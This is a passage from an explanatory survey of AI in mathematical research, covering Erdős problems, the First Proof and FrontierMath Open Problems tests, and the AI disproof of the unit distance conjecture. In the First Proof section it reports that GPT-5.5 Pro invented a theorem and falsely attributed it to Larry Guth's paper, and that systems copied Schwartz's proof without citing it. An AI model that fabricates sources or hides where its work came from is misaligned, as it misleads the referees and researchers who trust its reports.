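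The search is also hard to do well, because the older answers were in unlikely places. Besides the olympiad test, the passing remark and the website comment, the team found nearly all of the solution to Problem 659 in a 2014 blog post. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall contained a counterexample to Problem 707, decades before Erdős posed the question. In the experience of Feng and colleagues, researchers seldom duplicate one another in this way. They suspect that AI solutions to Erdős problems so often duplicate earlier work because the solutions are too simple to have attracted notice when a person found them. They think it plausible that people also found the four apparently new answers years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

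### Tao's record of who did what

After the surge of interest in late 2025, Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the problems. It separates work that AI did alone from work it did with people, and takes account of what was already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives these counts through 30 June 2026.

| Kind of contribution | Number of problems |
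|---|---|
| AI produced a solution alone | 57 |
| AI produced a solution, and people found earlier literature afterwards | 24 |
| AI built on literature that people already knew | 37 |
| People and AI worked together | 116 |
| AI searched the literature | 77 |

Collaboration is by far the largest class, and announcements that a model has "solved" a problem tend to leave out the human contribution. If the 57 and the 24 do not overlap, people have found a precedent for about three in ten of the solutions that AI produced alone. That share will probably grow, because further searching can move a problem from the first row to the second but will hardly ever move one back.

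The wiki is a better guide than press releases because it also records unflattering cases. But it lists contributions without counting failed attempts, and it gives trivial problems the same weight as famous ones. Bloom estimated that, as of August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as interesting and difficult as those he chose for FrontierMath Erdős.

### Why these problems suited AI

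Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. They also range from trivial to very hard, so AI with uneven abilities could solve some of them. Bloom had collected the problems on one website, and Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told the magazine that AI companies saw they could use the site as a benchmark. Before May 2026, though, hobbyists and students using publicly available models produced most of the new results, which surprised Bloom. Price's routine was to give a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and to repeat this until the proof seemed sound. He says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the final result, so he and Barreto found mathematicians who would.

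The attention a problem has had matters more for judging the results. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Feng and colleagues similarly think the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, and that the right expert could have easily settled any of them, except perhaps Problem 1051. But experts have little time, and a model that works through hundreds of neglected questions does useful work that no expert was going to do.

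Solving a problem that perhaps nobody had spent an afternoon on is weak evidence of ability. Adamczewski and Bloom name three exceptions, Problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. They call AI's solutions to these problems a watershed. For problems with such a long history of attempts, a literature search that finds no earlier solution is also more trustworthy, because the specialists who kept publishing partial results would very likely have come across a full one.

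Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős partly for this reason, as most had received a lot of attention in recent decades. All were open in August 2026, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. About 63% of the 372 were solved in full, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs. Forgotten olympiad questions cannot account for this many results, but someone still has to check the results for all 372 problems, and Feng and colleagues needed weeks to check 13.

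Even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Tao describes a spectrum of "contamination" by earlier literature. At one end, the model reproduces an existing proof. Towards the other, it combines known techniques in a way that amounts to real research. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work.

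Fewer experts may be willing to spend time on Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying now that AI can do it. If others do the same, the remaining problems will stay open partly because people have stopped working on them. When a model solves one, people will have put less effort into it than its age suggests.

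## First Proof and FrontierMath Open Problems: tests without published answers

With the Erdős problems, people had to search decades of papers after each success to find out whether the answer already existed. Test-makers can avoid most of that work by choosing questions whose answers no model could have read. They can take questions that mathematicians have just solved and keep the solutions secret until the test is over, as the university mathematicians behind First Proof do. Or they can take questions that nobody has solved and write a program that recognises a solution, as Epoch AI does in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

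### Ten questions and a week to answer them

Eleven mathematicians set the first ten questions of First Proof in February 2026. Each question had come up in the research of one of them, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. One asks whether every network contains a fairly large set of nodes whose links to one another make up, in a precise algebraic sense, only a small part of the network. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the answers had appeared in public, including online and in talks. The mathematicians posted the answers on the project's website in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Posting the encrypted answers first also made it hard to change one after seeing the entries.

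Entrants' models could search the web, so a forgotten paper containing the answer would have spoiled a question. The authors had tested about 20 candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models and dropped any for which a model found an earlier answer they had not known about.

Anyone could enter First Proof, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did. OpenAI's entry was not fully autonomous, despite the title of a blog post, *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that the company arranged exchanges between its model and ChatGPT to check and format the answers, and that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Picking can make a large difference. If a model proves a statement in 30% of its attempts, someone who can recognise a correct proof will find at least one among four attempts 76% of the time.

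Scientific American reports that the rules barred mathematical help from people, but several outside entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues with a model. Nobody enforced the rules, and the organisers did not grade the entries. An informal consensus in an online discussion was the only judgement of which answers were correct. The first round is therefore poor evidence of what any model could do by itself. Scientific American later called the results mixed, with the companies' internal efforts far ahead of their public models.

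### The organisers run the test themselves

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in May and June 2026, in which the organisers ran every system on their own account. Only systems built on publicly available models could enter. Each system received ten new questions, had 24 hours and got no further input. At least two specialists refereed each of the 39 answers without knowing which system had written it. The editors used the referees' reports to class each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Answers in the top two classes passed.

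Two candidate questions were dropped beforehand because their answers followed from published work. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model's search found a paper from which the other followed quickly. Several leading models had also failed to solve the remaining ten in 30-minute trials, so this test, like Humanity's Last Exam, started with questions that models had already failed.

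At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Problem 6, about a kind of lattice built from a tree, had taken its two setters four or five months of serious effort. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a proof for $11, and the referees found it complete. On Problem 4, the same model invented a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's setter, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove.

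### An unpublished answer with a published method

A problem with an unpublished answer can still be solvable by a published method. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, which settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For Problem 2, he posed a variant in which the band consists of triangles that stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know the proof might work on it for years.

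Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two copied even his labels without citing his paper, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument. The organisers say they would have flagged such a paper from a human author for plagiarism. Adapting the proof took mathematical skill, since the published theorem did not apply. But the systems' success is evidence of recombination, and Schwartz's estimate shows how much of the difficulty his paper had already removed.

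Problem 5 provides better evidence of originality. The problem is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and a sudden push at zero can settle into more than one long-run statistical state. Its setters needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil, a system that calls GPT-5.5 Pro and other models many times, proved this differently and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees judged the proof essentially flawless. The proof was new, although the setters had already proved the theorem.

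An answer key would have been little use for grading Problem 3, because ProofCouncil's answer and the setters' hardly overlap and neither is complete. Suppose several coins each have probability p of landing heads, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads will have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The setters could prove this for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the idea behind their proof, but it proved the statement for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as well as for fractions such as 2/7 and 2/9, and it found counterexamples for every other value between 1/3 and 1. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer and considered part of it new.

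### Nine out of ten by October

The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with longer proofs, up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that referees scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. They could give negative scores, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness was scored from −1 to 1 and that an answer needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. The table shows the results of both rounds and lists the models behind each system, as given in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and the earlier report.

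| Round | System | Main model | Passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
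| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Comparisons within a round are also unreliable with only ten problems. A system that could solve 80% of such problems would get seven or fewer right about 32% of the time and nine or more about 38% of the time, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil could easily be due to chance. Siege's score of 3 is hard to compare with any other because Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems.

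The gap between 9 and 0 is too large to be luck. Each October problem was solved by at least one system, so the test was close to saturation in its third round. Making it harder takes a lot of work. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year, and each question can't be reused once its answer is public. Specialists also have to read every new system's proofs from scratch.

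### A program instead of an answer key

Epoch AI released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026 and had expanded it to 50 problems by the end of July. No one knows the answers, so Epoch chose problems that ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check.

A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Here is one with four rows:

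```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

In February 2026 Epoch added the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which nobody had done. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. The number of ways to fill a grid of this size has more than 134,000 digits, so a computer can't try them all. But it can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

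Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier, which Epoch AI tests on similar problems with known solutions. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* says that some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, a program that quickly factors numbers no known method could factor in that time almost certainly uses a new method, even though a few successes do not prove that the method always works.

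Before anyone solves a problem, Bloom and two other mathematicians, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, help place it in one of four tiers of importance. If they are unsure, they choose the lower tier.

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical piece of work |
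| Major Advance | Most people in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know about it, whatever their area |

### Which problems have fallen

The first FrontierMath open problem to be solved, in March 2026, was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which consist of points and groups of those points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published it in 2019 after trying several times to prove it. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) describes the task as finding large hypergraphs that avoid a certain kind of partition. GPT-5.4 Pro found a construction with guidance from Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had also worked on the Erdős problems. Unlike the Tier 4 problem that the same model solved that month, this one had no known answer. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to write up the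 solution for publication.

In July Epoch removed the problem from the collection because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It was also too recent under the criteria in the table. In March Epoch had removed another problem that AI had solved, because no solution would be worth publishing. These judgements may have been sound, but removing a problem after AI has solved it lowers the number of solutions credited to AI. Epoch intends the collection to provide a "denominator", a stable number of problems against which to measure successes, but that number is less stable if the list can change after problems are solved.

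In August a team of people using AI solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23: whether the roots of some polynomial have a particular, very large set of symmetries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page quotes one of the solvers as saying it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch credited the solution to humans because it required clear evidence that the core ideas came from AI before crediting AI. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the 668-row Hadamard matrix, which three people had found together with Claude.

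In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was essential but people directed it. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A solution that counted as human in August could therefore have been reclassified as AI in September.

Epoch's log up to mid-September lists three solved problems, including the withdrawn one about hypergraphs. Epoch also reports that several problems now have the new label but does not list them, so three is a minimum. It publishes no percentage scores because it retires each problem once someone solves it, since a later model's solution would not be a discovery.

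### What a failure means

A model may fail on an open problem because the problem has no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object works but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. If so, a perfect mathematician would solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems, and the score would not show that the rest were impossible.

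One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Epoch included it although mathematicians disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Before that, a model's failure on this problem could have meant either that the model was weak or that the conjecture was true.

Results also depend on chance. In extra runs of their Erdős benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra proved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each. Epoch runs each model four times on each open problem, and a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem per attempt would fail all four about 20% of the time. Epoch stopped showing failed attempts on its website in June, so readers cannot see how many tries came before a success. OpenAI has bought access to the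 verifiers, which contain no solutions but let the company test as many attempts as it likes in private.

Verifiers can also be wrong, and Epoch withdrew two problems in July because their verifiers might have failed to recognise correct solutions. The need for a verifier also excludes most of mathematics, since a typical open problem asks for a proof of a general statement. Epoch accepts that its collection leans towards problems that ask for concrete objects, and that AI may be especially good at finding them. Success on these problems may therefore overstate what models can do in the rest of mathematics.

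### Unanswered questions from web forums

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects open questions from far more subjects. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people ask each other about anything from statistics to science fiction. They kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. Language models then removed questions that were vague or looked too easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

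People asked the questions in *UQ* because they wanted to know the answers, which is rarely why exam questions are asked. But a question left unanswered on a forum may have an answer elsewhere. Some, for example, ask for the title of a novel from part of its plot. A model could answer such a question by retrieval, so a correct answer in *UQ* is not always a new result.

*UQ* has no sealed answers or verifiers, so language models screen the replies for errors and volunteers review those that pass. The best model's replies passed the screening for 15% of the questions, and people have confirmed some of those replies as correct. The 15% does not measure correct answers, because Nie and colleagues designed the screening to rule out bad replies and warn that it is often wrong.

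### Conjectures drawn at random

Tests built from problems chosen for importance or ease of checking cannot measure how models would do on an ordinary conjecture. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Jenne, Brown and colleagues drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI models. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and about 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the same model.

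No specialist verified the answers, so the true success rate could be much lower. Many of the counterexamples were also trivial. In one case, a model offered a graph with a single point as a "literal counterexample", though the conjecture was presumably not meant to cover such a graph. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds of attempts that passed the check were standard examples that a specialist would try first.

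The same difficulty arises on a larger scale at the website Left to Solve, which invites people to have AI agents attempt 45,232 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a blog post, objects to headlines about 2,616 solved problems because reviewers had already classified many of the machine-checked submissions as answers to the wrong question. First Proof's referees would notice such an answer, but they can read only a few dozen proofs in a round.

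### Who found the question

In all of these tests, people choose the questions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that First Proof covers only the last and most clearly defined stage of research. They illustrate the earlier stages with the original Poincaré conjecture. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a way of gradually changing their shape.

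The earlier stages matter even for small results. Most of the first ten questions came from lemmas, the intermediate steps of longer proofs. First Proof notes that seeing which lemmas a proof needs takes significant effort. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt as saying that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

This also affects the comparison between months of human work and an $11 proof. The people who set Problem 6 had been working on a larger conjecture. They settled a special case in 2020 and did not realise until 2023 that they could prove something stronger. GPT-5.5 Pro was given the finished statement and told to prove it, so it did not have to determine whether the statement was true or why it was worth proving.

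Testing how well a model chooses research questions would require giving it a field and asking what is worth proving. Specialists could rate its suggestions, but their ratings may change once someone has tried the ideas, as Si and colleagues found with research proposals. The organisers of First Proof say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

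## The unit distance problem: a disproof that mathematicians understood and improved

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He returned to the question many times, and by 1995 he was offering $500 for an answer. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem.

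### Counting pairs on a grid

A square grid of 100 points has ten rows and ten columns. If neighbours are one unit apart, each row and each column contains 9 pairs of neighbours, which makes 180 pairs in total. In general, a square grid of n points has 2n − 2√n such pairs.

The same grid has more pairs of points at distance √5. This is the length of a chess knight's move, which goes two squares in one direction and one square at a right angle to it. On the ten-by-ten grid, 288 pairs of points are a knight's move apart. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √5 puts these pairs exactly one unit apart, so the rescaled grid has 108 more unit-distance pairs than the original.

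Larger grids have room for better distances. Away from the edges, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 and 8 at distance √5. It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By choosing the distance well, Erdős got about

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where c is a fixed positive number. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

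The best proven upper limit, roughly n^(4/3), dates from 1984. Most mathematicians nevertheless believed Erdős. One reason, Morrison writes in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, is that a similar limit had turned out to hold for most other ways of measuring distance.

### What the model proved

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

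A fixed δ refutes the conjecture however small it is, because the conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit. With δ = 0.01, the factor n^δ is 10 when n = 10^100 and ten billion when n = 10^1000. The rescaled grid is still far ahead at these sizes. With 10^100 points, it has more than a trillion times as many unit-distance pairs as points. By a rough estimate, a construction with δ = 0.01 overtakes the grid only when n has around 10^30 digits.

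### From the grid to richer number systems

The model's construction draws on algebraic number theory, which studies number systems made by adding the roots of equations to the ordinary whole numbers. Erdős's grid is the simplest case. A point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system some primes split into two factors that are mirror images of each other:

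$$5 = (2+i)(2-i), \qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both √65 from zero. Every further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices, so t primes give 2^t. But Erdős soon runs out of small primes, and each larger one lengthens the distance. The grid then has to grow to fit that distance, which offsets much of the gain.

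Adding √3 to the system produces numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, each described by four whole numbers. Mathematicians say that this system has degree 4. In a well-chosen system of degree D, one prime can split into D factors, which form D/2 mirror-image pairs. The same t primes then give 2^(Dt/2) choices. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, estimates that if the primes are all of about size T, the construction needs roughly T^(Dt/2) points. The number of neighbours each point has is therefore about

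$$2^{Dt/2} \approx n^{\log 2/\log T}$$

In Erdős's construction, T rises with n and the exponent falls towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the same primes and let the degree D grow, so T and the exponent stay constant.

This estimate leaves out two losses. First, the numbers in a system of degree D form a grid in D dimensions, which may be spread out too thinly, and the proof has to flatten a piece of that grid onto the plane. Second, unique factorisation can fail in such systems, so many of the choices do not correspond to actual numbers. Both losses usually grow steeply with the degree. The model's proof therefore requires an infinite sequence of systems in which each extra dimension multiplies the losses by no more than a fixed factor, and the work of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s supplies one. With enough primes, the gain from each dimension exceeds the loss, and the advantage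 compounds as the degree grows.

Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, illustrates the compounding with the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Adding two of its members can give 26 different results, and subtracting can give 25. In a d-dimensional version of the set, these counts become 26^d and 25^d, so with d = 100 there are about 50 times as many sums as differences. In the unit distance problem, most of the difficulty lies in keeping such an advantage after projecting the construction onto the plane.

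### A shorter proof and a larger exponent

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of the nine, Daniel Litt, quickly convinced himself that the argument was correct. The model had used several primes, which required a delicate balance between the number of primes and what was needed to make them split. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that it could be simplified by using a single prime and its powers. The companion paper uses the prime 101 and sets out the whole argument in a few pages.

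In that version, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need more than 10^37 digits before n^δ reached 10. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) tightens every step and raises δ to 0.014. It also allows primes that split only partly, so it can use many more of the small ones. The paper is about as long as the original.

Others improved on Sawin's figure within a week, with AI's help. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public record of the best bounds, lists 1.0318 on 21 May, one day after the announcement, and 1.0358 about four days later. The first improvement kept Sawin's argument but used better lists of primes, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced. The second combined ideas from people and from the same model. Sawin also proved that this method cannot reach an exponent above about 1.243, which is less than 4/3, so closing the gap completely will take another idea.

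Anthropic's model Mythos also disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Mythos often took a different approach from OpenAI's model. Tao worked through one of these approaches, which uses only the square roots of ordinary primes and needs less number theory. He placed it between the other two constructions.

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the number system | Pairs one unit apart |
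|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | Grows | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| Mythos | Grows | Grows | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI's model | Fixed | Grows | n^(1 + c) |

Tao can easily imagine people or AI finding the middle construction first and then refining it into OpenAI's. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the disproof was a fluke of one model. It is weaker evidence that Mythos could have made the discovery unprompted, because by then anyone who posed the problem knew the conjecture was false.

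### Why Gowers was relieved

Fields medalist Tim Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked.

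Gowers has since tried to make this distinction more precise. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without the hints could try every set, but the number of sets doubles with each yes-or-no hint, from 1,024 for ten hints to about a trillion for forty. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the next to build on Erdős's grid. Sawin told Gowers that a useful third would be to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small.

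Gowers suspects that the complete list is fairly short. He thinks the proof of a related Erdős conjecture, about the minimum number of different distances among n points, would need a much longer list. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either list. If he is right, AI has an advantage on problems whose solutions take a few unlikely steps. Models can draw on an enormous amount of mathematics and their time isn't scarce, so they can work hard on a statement that is probably false.

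He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation", and said that no earlier AI proof came close to that standard. He also expected that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### How the experts missed it

Bloom thinks that to find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. If one in ten of the people working on the problem met each of the last three conditions, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would meet all three.

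Those who did start along this path got discouraging results. Sawin explains that if one fixes a number system of any degree and enlarges the set of points, the method gives the same bound as Erdős's grid. Those calculations give no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in number systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "very scary" because such calculations are hard to control and often fail.

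The model seems to have persisted longer. In OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, most of the attempts are at counterexamples. One takes d arrows of length one and uses every sum of them as a point. This links each of the 2^d points to d others, which gives fewer unit distances than the grid. The model also considers the corners of regular polygons and points from finite number systems before it turns to systems of high degree. OpenAI rewrote this record, so it is a better guide to which ideas came up than to how the model chose between them.

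Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that they would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof, but they had no reason to meet. In her view, the model succeeded more because it attempted something that no group of experts had attempted than because it out-thought them. She adds that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and OpenAI's announcement gives no count of the other Erdős problems on which the model failed.

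### Is it only recombination?

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes the tools as old and their application to this problem as apparently new. Readers can check this for each ingredient of the disproof in the companion paper.

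| Ingredient | Earlier use | Use in the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a set of points as a number system | Erdős's grid, in effect | An endless sequence of systems replaces a single one |
| Sorting many candidates into a few classes, so that one class must hold many | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, on how factorisation fails in number systems | The proof needs a great many suitable numbers, where they needed one |
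| Endless towers of number systems with limited costs | Golod and Shafarevich, then designers of codes and sphere packings | The towers supply sets of points in the plane |
| Towers in which chosen primes keep splitting | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | A weaker version of the same argument |

Every row has a precedent, so the objection is right about the individual parts, but the mathematicians could not find an earlier paper that combined them. Alon and colleagues say that using number systems to look for counterexamples was not entirely new, but that the growing degree was. Tsimerman had the right tools and had considered the right idea, yet his attempt failed, which is good evidence that the remaining step was not obvious.

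The proof would certainly count as new if a human had written it. Tsimerman, like Gowers, would have accepted it for any journal. Litt compares it with Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both solved well-known problems with short, clever arguments. These mathematicians were not entirely independent, because OpenAI had asked them to comment, and Quanta Magazine reports that Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to join OpenAI. But the proof is public, and other mathematicians have since reworked it and built on it.

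"Recombination" therefore describes how the model reached the result, but the result is still new. The method belongs to the second of the four grades of novelty, and the sets of points belong to the third, because nobody had built them before. The disproof does not reach the fourth grade. Bloom asks whether mathematicians now understand this kind of geometry better, and his answer is "a moderated yes". They have learned that number theory bears on it far more than they suspected, but the disproof contains no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture would probably have required some.

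The objection is stronger as a complaint about credit. Wood points out that the model's paper doesn't cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a person who left out such references didn't know the work and had the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that has in some sense read everything. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thinks the chain of thought indicates that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, and asks whether those three mathematicians had expected an AI company to profit from it.

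### What people learned from it

Mathematicians learned something from the model's proof, so the model did more than repeat what they already knew. The clearest sign that they learned from it is a second disproof, which four of them had finished by the end of May.

The second problem concerns sums and products. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums of two members and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. Evenly spaced numbers produce few sums, and repeated doubling produces few products. In the 1970s Erdős conjectured that any large set of N numbers has almost N² sums or almost N² products. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets in which both counts stay below N^(2−c), for a fixed c of at least 0.00000087. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

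They write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number systems of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested a short proof of one lemma, but they describe the main ideas as their own. Bloom wrote his explanation of both disproofs for the person he had been a month earlier, when he knew little algebraic number theory. Sawin already knew the number theory well, but he could still learn from the model that the theory applied to problems like these and that the degree should grow.

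This is strong evidence that mathematicians learned something from the model. People can praise a proof or check it line by line without gaining an idea they can use elsewhere. Bloom and his colleagues successfully applied the idea to a different problem, which the model had not worked on. The evidence would be weaker if they had already planned to try the same approach, but they say that the counterexample prompted them.

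Tao reports that the mathematician Cosmin Pohoata calls this technique "vertical amplification", in contrast to Erdős's "horizontal" kind, which added more primes. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) started from a plan to use number systems of high degree on another geometric question. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that sets like those of Bloom and his colleagues cannot violate the sum-product conjecture inside one fixed number system. That kind of construction therefore needs the growing degree that had put Tsimerman off.

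Some of the activity shows only renewed interest in the problem. That interest led Senger (2026) to publish an unfinished argument, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, which does not draw on the model's approach.

Models also built on the disproof. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes an agent that refuted the conjecture by itself, so a publicly available model could take the same step as Bloom and his colleagues. In computer science, Saha, Xu and Ye (2026), in *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, studied the task of finding the two points in a set that are furthest apart. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and the known shortcuts save less and less as the number of dimensions rises. The same shortage of small primes that limited Erdős's grid had hindered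 earlier attempts to prove that this loss is unavoidable.

Saha and two colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a link to OpenAI's proof and asked it to use the idea to improve the best known result. After several rounds of encouragement and correction, it produced a proof, which they checked and largely rewrote. The proof shows that, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computation is true, no method can save much once the number of dimensions grows with n, however slowly. Saha and her colleagues contributed almost no mathematics to the first draft beyond that prompt, but they thought of trying the new idea on this problem.

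## Navier–Stokes and the Unique Games Conjecture: how much came from earlier human work

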